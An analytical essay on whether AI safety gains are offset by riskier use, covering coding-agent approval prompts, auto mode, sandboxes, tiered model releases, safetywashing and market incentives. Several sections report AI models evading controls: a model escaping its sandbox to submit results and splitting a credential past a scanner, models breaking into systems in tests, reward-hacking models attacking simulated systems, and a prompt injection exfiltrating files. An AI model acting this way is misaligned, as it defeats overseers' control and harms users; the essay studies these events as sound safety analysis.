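Before 1815, coal miners in north-east England often worked by the light of a naked flame, which could ignite leaking methane. Humphry Davy's safety lamp surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, which cooled the burning gas enough to stop it igniting the gas outside. According to Reason, owners then sent miners into places they had judged too dangerous before, and explosions became more frequent.

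The figures partly support him. A House of Commons committee reported in 1835 that 447 people died in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it, a rise of 20 per cent. That year, an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 men and boys in a seam that miners could work only with the lamp.

But the region's coal output probably grew by more than 20 per cent between the two periods, so deaths per tonne may have fallen. The extra deaths count as offsetting only if the lamp made that growth possible, and not if demand for coal would have caused it anyway. The early lamps also protected less well than people hoped. A strong draught could push the flame through the gauze, and the light was so poor that some miners opened the lamp. Dangerous new workings were therefore only one of several reasons why deaths did not fall.

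Reason gives a similar example of marine radar, which let ships go faster through busy waters. In July 1956 the Italian liner Andrea Doria was crossing fog off Nantucket at 21.8 knots, close to its full speed of 23, while its officers followed the Swedish ship Stockholm on radar. The ships collided and 51 people died. Without radar, the captain would have had more reason to slow down. However, captains took such risks long before radar. The Titanic was doing about 22 knots when it hit an iceberg in 1912, after several warnings of ice, so the Andrea Doria collision illustrates Reason's idea well but is weak evidence for it.

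### Coding agents that ask permission less often

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally asked the user to approve almost every command and file change. These requests soon became tedious, and users, not Anthropic, weakened the safeguard, as Rasmussen would expect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. By then 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the program to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off.

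Anthropic then built two replacements. The first is a sandbox, an environment in which the agent can reach only approved files and internet addresses. The agent works freely inside it and needs permission only to go outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, found that its sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones.

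The other replacement is auto mode, in which a separate AI model judges risky actions before they run. It became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic compared it with human approval:

| Check | Dangerous actions caught | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers answering requests | 13.6% | One planted command for each of 1,053 testers |
| Paid testers who had already answered 50 or more | about 5% | The same study |
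| Auto mode | 89% | The same planted commands |
| Auto mode, in an earlier test | 83% | 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped |
| Auto mode's fast first filter alone | 93% | The same 52 cases |

The last two rows show a trade between protection and production within the safeguard itself. The fast filter alone catches more dangerous actions but also blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, so a slower check reviews whatever it flags. This cuts the harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from about 7 to 17 per cent. Using the filter alone might not have been safer in practice, since more interruptions could have led users to go back to switching the checks off.

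Both Peltzman and Reason would predict that people give a safer agent more work and less supervision, and this happened. Anthropic says that Claude now works alone for longer, and that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though some of these customers may have been busier to begin with. The extra work is small compared with the improvement in checking. The testers let through 86 per cent of the planted commands and auto mode let through 11 per cent, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through.

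The result depends heavily on who approves the actions. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had little reason to worry about damage. Data from real use also favour auto mode, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may differ, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the product. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The risk from each task has therefore probably fallen for the typical user and risen for the most careful ones.

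These figures count dangerous actions but don't measure how much damage each could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the chance of a failure has fallen while the damage a failure could cause keeps growing. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. If failures became ten times rarer while the damage from each grew twentyfold, expected harm would double. Anthropic doesn't say how much either has changed, so outsiders can't tell whether its own use of agents has become more or less dangerous.

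The company writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", which is a plain description of risk compensation. But the perimeter has had gaps. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic.

Anthropic has also loosened containment for practical reasons. Cowork, its agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's real one. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that plans the agent's next step outside. It also moved add-on programs outside, partly because they kept breaking. The agent's own code still runs inside, and Anthropic judges that moving the planning part reduced security only slightly. That may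 well be right, but Rasmussen thinks defences usually erode through small changes like these, each made for a good reason, and judging the changes one at a time would not reveal the erosion.

### One model at two levels of protection

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it made a successor available to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version, Claude Fable 5, passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company had set the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and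 quickly".

The theories predict that a company held back by fear of harm will use a filter this way. The case resembles the earlier example, in which a filter let a company release its stronger model within its own limit on harm. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would presumably have released the model publicly later, so the safeguards made possible any harm that gets past them.

On 1 September Anthropic repeated the arrangement with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the hacking safeguard uses a monitor to screen the model's internal activity and a second AI model to examine suspicious conversations, and Opus 4.8 usually answers any request that they block. The safeguard intervened throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 made hackers no more capable than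 they already were with Opus 4.8. The difference is large without the safeguard. Mythos 5.1 took complete control of its target in 222 of 410 attempts to attack the software that runs web page code in Chrome.

Anthropic's conclusion depends on the safeguard working, and the company describes defeating it as extremely difficult but not impossible. The safeguard also covers less than it did in June. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it now interrupts Claude Code users about 60 per cent less often per session, partly because it raises fewer false alarms and partly because Anthropic now allows the public model to look for weaknesses in software, though not to write the code that exploits them. Removing false alarms doesn't put the public at greater risk, but allowing the search for weaknesses helps attackers with their first step as well as helping defenders. Anthropic doesn't say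 how much of the 60 per cent reduction comes from each change.

Reason would expect safeguards to loosen gradually after a quiet summer, but this summer was not quiet, and some of the evidence is against loosening. Anthropic kept stricter hacking safeguards on Fable 5.1 than on Claude Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. In biology, it judged Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but kept the same safeguards because the model had not reached the company's next threshold. A more capable model with the same protection is probably somewhat more dangerous. For hacking, whether the danger rose or fell depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards and what they do with the weaknesses they find, and nobody outside the company can measure either.

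### Access restored after a scare

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of staff a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two incidents. In one, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the public contest it was working on required participants to submit results to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted its results to the website. In the other, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them later.

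OpenAI withdrew the model from staff. The old controls had checked each action separately, and many of the steps looked harmless alone, so OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can pause the work. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and wrote new tests based on the incidents. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access.

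Peltzman's model and Reason's account both predict that a company will restore access once it feels protected. The risk probably fell compared with the first period of use, because staff regained limited access to a better-guarded model. It rose compared with the pause, when nobody was using the model. OpenAI had not yet used the new protection to give more people access than before, so this case shows a company returning to its old exposure but does not clearly show offsetting.

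The evidence for the new safeguards is weaker than it sounds. In one of the misses that OpenAI rated as low-severity, the model ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. In another, without good reason, the model logged into its user's other machines and tried to reach colleagues' machines. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people judge such events too leniently when they cause no harm. OpenAI also reports no serious evasion in the several weeks since access resumed, but that period is too short to be strong evidence of safety.

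The user can overrule the monitor and tell the model to continue. Claude Code users told it to continue 97 per cent of the time, so this check may become less effective once alarms are routine. OpenAI says it is adjusting the system to interrupt people less without weakening it. Auto mode's two filters show how difficult that is, since fewer interruptions there meant more missed dangers.

OpenAI published this post on 20 July, the day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a hacking test, whereas the post describes monitoring the model when staff use it. A safeguard built after one kind of failure may not cover another.

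### Moving engineers to protection

Companies also move resources toward protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a shift that began in early April. The company reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic explained that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", which fits Reason's account of production outpacing protection. Claude Mythos Preview was an attractive target for theft, and the company's own agents had multiplied beyond what its old controls could handle.

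The company had also been producing training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged flawed tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. A model can learn to cheat on flawed tasks. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, the model became willing to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems to get a better score.

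Drift alone would not have predicted this, since Anthropic changed course about three months before it discovered the break-ins by its models. The change fits Peltzman's model, in which people choose more protection when they see more danger. It also fits Rasmussen's theory, because he allowed that management can push back against drift, though he doubted that the push would last.

Anthropic intended its push to be temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, around the public release of Fable 5. A company that was building up protection to trade it for production would follow the same timetable. The criteria are the main evidence against that reading, because they made a team's return depend on the state of its defences, not on the time since the scare. Outsiders would have to see the criteria to judge how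 demanding they were.

The size of the sacrifice is also hard to judge, because Anthropic doesn't give its total number of engineers. If the 150 engineers were away for two or three months, they gave up 25 to 38 engineer-years of product work. As a result of their security work, computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless somebody has approved it, and fewer people and programs have permanent access to the files that contain the models.

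These measures probably reduced the risk of theft and of harm from agents inside the company. They did much less to reduce the risk from tests run by outside firms, which Anthropic says the effort missed. The three break-ins it disclosed in July happened in those tests, some of them while the engineers were still working on security. The company has since added real-time checks that stop a test when a model tries to escape.

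## Telling offsetting apart from safety work that improves the product

Business customers who used auto mode got more work done, but its safety may not be the reason. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the feature on 24 March, calls it a safer way to run long tasks. It also explains that constant approval requests had stopped users from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode removed most of those requests, so people had a reason to give the agent more work even if they had never worried about the danger.

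Much safety work also makes a system more useful. Use then grows for ordinary commercial reasons, and the harm from the added use can look like offsetting even if nobody responded to the safety gain by taking more risk.

### Safety work that customers would pay for

Training on human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer, is the best-known example of safety work that improves the product. People tend to prefer answers that are correct and complete as well as inoffensive and safe, so even a company with no interest in safety would want to use the method. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses it as safety research and notes that companies have refined it extensively and still rely on it in their leading systems.

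Fewer false statements and better instruction-following also make a model both safer and more useful. A model that invents fewer legal cases does less harm to the lawyers who rely on it, and they will pay more for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as increasingly reliable but still prone to basic errors that limit their usefulness in many settings. Fixing those errors would prevent accidents and win customers. The report also describes safeguards that several developers added to new models because they couldn't confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. These safeguards do almost nothing for ordinary customers, and they make the product worse when they block a harmless question about chemistry.

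Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, compare a model with two possible successors. Both score better than the original on a safety measure, but only one is also more capable. It is unclear whether the more capable successor makes the world safer, because it can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage in the wrong hands. They call the added capability a *capabilities externality*. They point out that search engines, advertising and translation systems already used human feedback to work better, and that training a model on people's preferences across many tasks can make it more generally intelligent, since "users prefer smarter models".

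They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether a model is as confident as it should be) and honesty. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because every developer wants accuracy anyway. More generally, they want researchers to measure how much a technique improves both safety and general ability. For example, image-recognition models that classify pictures more accurately also tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar ones, but some methods improve detection without improving classification.

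In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika briefly considered the objection that safety work will create a false sense of safety and lead companies to release models earlier. They replied that many companies lacked credible safety efforts, but that researchers should be on guard against this effect in future. Their two measurements can't detect it, because a technique that adds no capability can still lead a company to take more risk. Such techniques are the best place to look for offsetting, because they don't make the product more useful in other ways.

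Kroll and colleagues think many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functionality. They also argue that organizations have incentives to put effort into functionality instead, because safety work seems to add cost and delay. If they are right, companies will favour safety techniques that also improve the product, and when use grows after a safety improvement, there will usually be more than one explanation.

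### How closely safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely AI models' results on safety tests track their general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. Different capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other.

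| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognizes everyday ethical norms | 82.2% |
| The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| People prefer the model's answers in blind comparisons | 62.1% |
| The model refuses harmful requests despite tricks written by people | −31.4% |
| The model doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| The model lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

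Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to general capability. They call it *safetywashing* when a developer presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, some questions in a test of social bias contain enough information to settle the answer. Google DeepMind has reported scores on those questions as a safety measure, but they mostly reflect reading comprehension and have a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability.

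A developer can improve its scores in the top rows of the table by training a larger model, which it would probably have done anyway. If use then grows, the better safety score is a poor explanation for the growth. In the bottom rows, larger models score worse unless the developer works to prevent it. If a developer improves one of these scores and use grows, the safety improvement is a more plausible cause.

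A correlation across models doesn't show what a technique does to one model. Across the chat models, the Brier score, which mixes accuracy with calibration, correlated 95.5 per cent with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration correlated only 20.1 per cent. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. To learn whether a technique improves the product, researchers should therefore test the same model with and without it.

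The 2024 figures come from models that are now old. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) repeats the claim that safety scores rise with general capability, but two other recent studies find a weaker link. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. The more knowledgeable ones did better on simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 60 per cent) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −44 per cent with safe behaviour). In a wider group of 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −16 per cent, though the change could be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on which company built them.

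*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. For these kinds of harm, developers can't count on more capable models to be safer, so an improvement in avoiding harm is more likely to reflect deliberate safety work.

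A model can also seem safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues note that AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models they compared, and the second-worst score on graduate-level science questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design weapons. If a developer replaces a weak model with a strong one, harm can rise even if the safeguards improve.

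### A worked example

Suppose a company's agent does 1 million tasks a month and takes 2 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, or 2,000 a month. The company adds a safeguard that halves the rate, and a year later the agent does 1.6 million tasks a month. Harmful actions have fallen to 1,600 a month, but they would have fallen to 1,000 if use had stayed the same. Growth in use seems to have cancelled 600 of the 1,000 harmful actions the safeguard would have prevented each month at the original level of use, an offset share of 60 per cent.

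Now suppose the agent would have reached 1.5 million tasks without the safeguard, because AI agents were becoming popular everywhere. It would have taken 3,000 harmful actions a month. The safeguard alone would have cut these to 1,500, but people added 100,000 tasks because of it, which led to another 100 harmful actions and brought the total to 1,600. The offset share is 100/1,500, or about 7 per cent.

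| Monthly tasks without the safeguard | Harmful actions without it | With it, same number of tasks | With it, 1.6 million tasks | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 60% |
| 1.2 million | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 33% |
| 1.5 million | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 7% |
| 1.6 million | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0% |
| 1.8 million | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,600 | −11% |

In the last row, the safeguard drives customers away, perhaps because it blocks too many harmless actions, and harm falls more than the engineers expected. The company would see the same harm rates and the same 1.6 million tasks in every row. Only the first column differs, and nobody can observe it directly.

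In general, if *N* is the number of tasks without the safeguard, *M* the number with it, and the harm rate falls from *h*₀ to *h*₁,

offset share = (*M*/*N* − 1) × *h*₁/(*h*₀ − *h*₁).

The last factor is 1 when a safeguard halves the harm rate and 1/9 when it removes 90 per cent of the harm. Growth in use therefore offsets little of the gain from a very effective safeguard, only 11 per cent in the second case even if the safeguard caused use to double. This assumes that the average harmful action does as much damage as before, which may be wrong if people also give the agent more dangerous work.

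The right value of *N* also depends on the question. Suppose the agent would have done 1.2 million tasks without the safeguard, the safeguard's convenience alone would have raised this to 1.5 million, and its safety adds another 100,000. A researcher testing Peltzman's model should start from 1.5 million and report that growth cancels 7 per cent of the benefit. Someone deciding whether to develop the safeguard should start from 1.2 million, because the convenience comes with the safety. Growth then cancels 33 per cent of the benefit, although most of that growth comes from the added convenience, which benefits customers.

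### Finding out why use grew

One test is whether the developer would have adopted the technique if it had no safety benefit. The answer is almost certainly yes for human feedback and almost certainly no for a filter against weapons requests. Auto mode is a mixed case. Its convenience would have appealed to any developer, but Claude Code already had a setting that skipped every check, so a company that cared only about convenience had no need for a second AI model to judge each action. Some customers wanted both convenience and safety. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because repeated permission requests were pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely. This test doesn't measure what share of a safety gain was offset, but it identifies the cases where growth has fewer explanations other than offsetting.

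A better way to estimate *N* is to compare growth in dangerous and safer tasks. People offset a safety gain mainly when danger was holding them back, so offsetting should increase use most in dangerous tasks. Suppose the agent in the example mostly handles payments, where mistakes are costly, and the company also sells a writing assistant that can do little damage. If writing tasks grew by 50 per cent over the year and payment tasks by 60 per cent, payment tasks would probably have grown by about 50 per cent without the safeguard, and the offset share is 7 per cent. If writing tasks didn't grow at all, an offset share of 60 per cent is more plausible. The comparison would mislead if payment tasks grew faster for another reason, such as the company connecting the agent to more banks.

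Differences in timing can serve the same purpose. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026 but left it optional for large organizations, which it planned to switch about a month later. Researchers could compare how quickly use grew in the two groups before and after 14 August, as studies of seat belt laws compared American states that introduced them in different years. Large organizations may adopt new software more slowly, so researchers would have to compare changes in growth, not the amount of use. The comparison would also cover only about a month, which is a short time for people to learn to trust a feature.

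The release of Claude Fable 5 is a clearer case. Use grew exactly where risk had prevented it, and the filters that made the release possible have little commercial value of their own. The offset share still can't be calculated, because nobody outside Anthropic knows when it would have released the model without the filters.

Another clue is whether people withdraw when a safeguard fails. If customers of the agent in the example learned that the harm rate was back at 2 per 1,000, those who came for the added safety should leave. A fall from 1.6 to 1.5 million tasks would support the estimate of 7 per cent, and a fall to 1 million would support 60 per cent. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff after the sandbox incident, which is evidence that access had depended on confidence in the controls.

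Continued use after a failure is weaker evidence. Customers may not have heard about the failure, may have come to depend on the product, or may have grown used to the danger, as NASA's engineers did. Claude Code's auto mode is designed to withdraw autonomy by going back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. But this happens when the safeguard is stopping actions, so it doesn't show how people react when the safeguard fails to stop them.

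### An estimate for auto mode

Anthropic has published more of the necessary figures for auto mode than for most safeguards. If the share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm (6.3 per cent with manual approval, 2.4 per cent in auto mode) approximates the harm rate, and the 25 per cent rise in pull requests approximates the growth in use, the offset share is 0.25 × 2.4/3.9, or about 15 per cent. On these assumptions, use would have to rise to more than 2.6 times its original level before auto mode did more harm than manual approval.

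This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- *The customers were no busier to begin with.* If half of the 25 per cent would have existed without auto mode, the offset share falls to about 7 per cent.
- *The extra work came from more sessions.* If it came from longer sessions instead, the figure of 2.4 per cent already includes it, and the offset share is about 11 per cent.
- *The safety systems flagged the same fraction of sessions in both modes.* If they flagged auto mode sessions twice as often, perhaps because those sessions were longer, the offset share rises to 80 per cent. If they flagged them 2.6 times as often, auto mode brought no safety gain at all.

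The fraction of sessions flagged in each mode is therefore the most important missing number. Anthropic also compares auto mode only with manual approval, although a quarter of interactive sessions began with no checks. Those sessions were probably more harmful, so the true safety gain may be larger than estimated. The flagged sessions also came from accounts that let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, while the pull requests came from a different group, business customers.

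Figures on autonomy show why *N* is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1 per cent of Claude Code's uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Auto mode launched more than two months later. A researcher who compared October with the following summer and credited all the growth to auto mode would overstate offsetting. The earlier trend cannot simply be extended either, because the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

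Better models were probably not the only cause of the longer runs, because the increase was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks, but says it can't separate these causes. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. This resembles drivers learning that a car is safer than they thought, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users also interrupted Claude in 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They had partly replaced approving actions with interrupting, so the rise in automatic approval overstates the added risk.

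A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes auto mode's launch, finds that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Anthropic could use its records to compare weekly hours for users with and without access to auto mode, before and after 24 March, which would give a much better estimate of *N* than the figure for pull requests.

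### What the system card for Astra leaves out

System cards compare how models behave in controlled tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's rate of false statements was 4.2 per cent, down from Sol's 12.2 per cent. It also reports that Astra never tried to go beyond its authorized scope in testing, while Sol without safeguards did so 48 per cent of the time.

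The fall in false statements reduces harm, and use would have to grow about 2.9-fold to cancel that reduction. But greater accuracy also makes Astra a better product, so growth in use wouldn't show that customers or OpenAI were taking more risk because of the improvement. An estimate of offsetting would need the number of tasks people gave Astra and the number they would have given an equally accurate model that was no safer in other ways.

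Scope violations are a better candidate because customers probably care less about them than about accuracy. However, a measured harm rate of zero makes the offset share zero however much use grows. This is misleading, because even 100 tests without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Comparing Astra with Sol without safeguards also exaggerates the gain for customers, who used Sol with its safeguards on.

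Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, was not encouraged by specific misbehaviours falling from a high rate to about zero, according to Transformer. Training against the behaviours that appear in tests could produce such scores without making the model much safer elsewhere. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack far more often than Sol did, which is another reason for caution. If that test represents real use better than OpenAI's does, the model itself brought no safety gain to offset.

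### Better data

The most reliable way to estimate how customers respond would be a random trial, like the one with Munich taxis. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its customers and count tasks and harmful actions in both groups for several months. It could then measure *N* directly in the group without the safeguard. A trial that withheld protection against serious harm would be hard to justify, but companies often introduce features gradually, and they could choose at random which customers get them first.

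The count of harmful actions should also reflect how much damage each one does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring how much more harm a person can do with a model than with existing tools. By this standard, a dangerous answer that anyone could find in a library counts for little. Anthropic has already rated nearly a million agent actions by risk and found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Repeating these ratings after a new safeguard is introduced would show whether customers had begun to hand over more dangerous work, which a count of tasks would miss.

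Even a perfect trial with customers can't show how the company itself responds. To learn that, outsiders would need a dated record of the company's plans, written before the safeguard existed, that lists which models and features it was holding back and why. If the company later released exactly those models and features and cited the safeguard as the reason, offsetting would be a much better explanation than ordinary growth.

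## Whether customers' demand for reliability holds offsetting back

Customers may give a developer a reason to keep a safety gain. If its agent wipes a customer's database, the customer can move to a rival, so a developer that used every safety gain to build faster or riskier systems would lose sales. But customers who weigh risks this way also trust a more reliable agent with riskier work.

Suppose a travel agency can give an AI agent four kinds of task, 1,000 of each a month. A mistake costs the agency $50 in the first kind, $150 in the second, $300 in the third and $600 in the fourth. The agent saves $2 of staff time per task, so the agency hands over a kind of task only if mistakes will cost it less than $2 per task on average:

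| Mistakes per 1,000 tasks | Tasks handed over | Expected damage a month | Damage without the newly added tasks | Offset share of the latest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | $2,000 | | |
| 5 | 3,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $2,200 | $1,000 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 | 0 |

When mistakes fall from 10 to 5 per 1,000, the agency adds the $300 tasks and the damage rises by a quarter. The agency still benefits, because its savings minus damage rise from $2,000 to $3,500. The developer benefits too, because it sells 50 per cent more tasks. It would have missed those sales if it had used its safety gain to make the agent faster and left the mistakes at 10. Demand therefore gives the developer a reason to use the gain to reduce mistakes, but the customer then offsets the reduction by handing over more tasks. Once the agency has no more tasks to hand over,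 each improvement reduces damage without being offset.

### When customers can't tell which system is safer

The agency in the example knows how often the agent fails. Suppose instead that two developers sell agents, one with 10 mistakes per 1,000 tasks and one with 5, and the agency can't tell them apart. It assumes 7.5 for both and hands over only the first two kinds of task, because a $300 mistake would now cost an average of $2.25 per task. The safer developer sells 2,000 tasks, the same as its rival, and earns nothing extra from being safer. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons". The agency's ignorance also prevents offsetting, since the safer agent does only $1,000 of damage. But that ignorance leaves developers with little reason to build a safer agent.

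*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that AI is such a market, because buyers hear the same marketing language from everyone and discount all of it equally. Customers may also reward unreliability. Chatbots that tell people what they want to hear get higher user satisfaction scores but give worse answers, in some cases including guidance for self-harm.

The paper argues for independent certification, and stressing the problem helps its case. It also cites surveys by Bain and IBM in which firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. Both companies sell services in this field, so the surveys are weak evidence, but the result fits the prediction from the travel agency example that a firm uses more AI when it feels protected.

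*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is less pessimistic about ordinary accidents, because developers' indemnities and insurers' policies are also signals of quality. A company is unlikely to promise to pay for failures unless it expects few of them. But a business that uses an AI system widely may struggle to foresee the consequences.

Customers don't always put safety first either, as the many Claude Code users who switched off approval requests showed.

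### A developer and the firms that build on its model

Many of a developer's customers are firms that put its model into products of their own. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
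2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms compete for sales.

Firms that buy a model lose money from accidents through fines or lost reputation, but the provider has no direct losses. The provider still gains from safety because these firms will pay more for a model that needs less extra training.

Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety training, the point at which more training would cost more than the accidents it prevents. The provider's training counts toward this total, though less than the firm's own, since the provider's data fit the firm's task less closely. Suppose each firm wants a total of 100, and the provider's examples are worth their square root to the firm:

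| Provider's training examples | Worth to each firm | Firm's own training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Between the first row and the third, the provider does 25 times as much safety training, but accidents per task don't change. The firms cut their own training by the same amount, so the offset share is 1. This is crowding out by customers, who save money and accept the same risk as before. Beyond 10,000 examples, the firms have nothing left to cut, and the offset share falls to 0. Tsoy finds that a provider with enough customers will go beyond this point, since its training benefits all of them.

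Competition has mixed effects. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which makes each firm want more safety. If five firms sell nearly identical products, Tsoy's formulas can imply that each does about twice as much training as would maximize the industry's profits. But each of the five also sells less than it would with a single rival, and in the same example it does about a fifth less training.

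The provider tends to do too little safety training because it gets only part of what the training is worth to the firms. With flat fees, equal bargaining power and the square-root rule, it does a quarter of the training that would maximize joint profits, as long as the firms still do some themselves. In that range the shortfall wastes money but causes no extra accidents, because the firms make up the difference. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, in which competition lowers the fees but doesn't change the amount of safety training.

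In this model, accidents per task never rise when the provider does more to make its AI safe, but total harm can. Safer AI lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more. Suppose each of 1,000 bookings carries 50 units of expected harm to travellers that training cannot remove and 1 unit that it can. Better training cuts the removable harm to 0.6 units, and sales grow by 1 per cent. Total harm rises from 51,000 to 51,106, whereas at constant sales it would have fallen to 50,600. The offset share is about 1.27. Total harm can rise this way only if training cannot remove most of it, which may be true of some products and not others.

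Tsoy's most important assumption is that firms lose something when accidents happen, which the model doesn't derive from customers' behaviour. If three quarters of the harm fell on strangers and the firm lost nothing from it, the firm's loss per accident would fall by three quarters. If the accident rate halves when training doubles, the firm would then want only half as much training, and accidents would be twice as frequent. The model also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that safety training never makes the system less useful.

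### When prices restrain the AI agents themselves

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, uses "market discipline" to mean the effect of wages and prices on how AI agents behave. The term usually means that buyers punish bad sellers.

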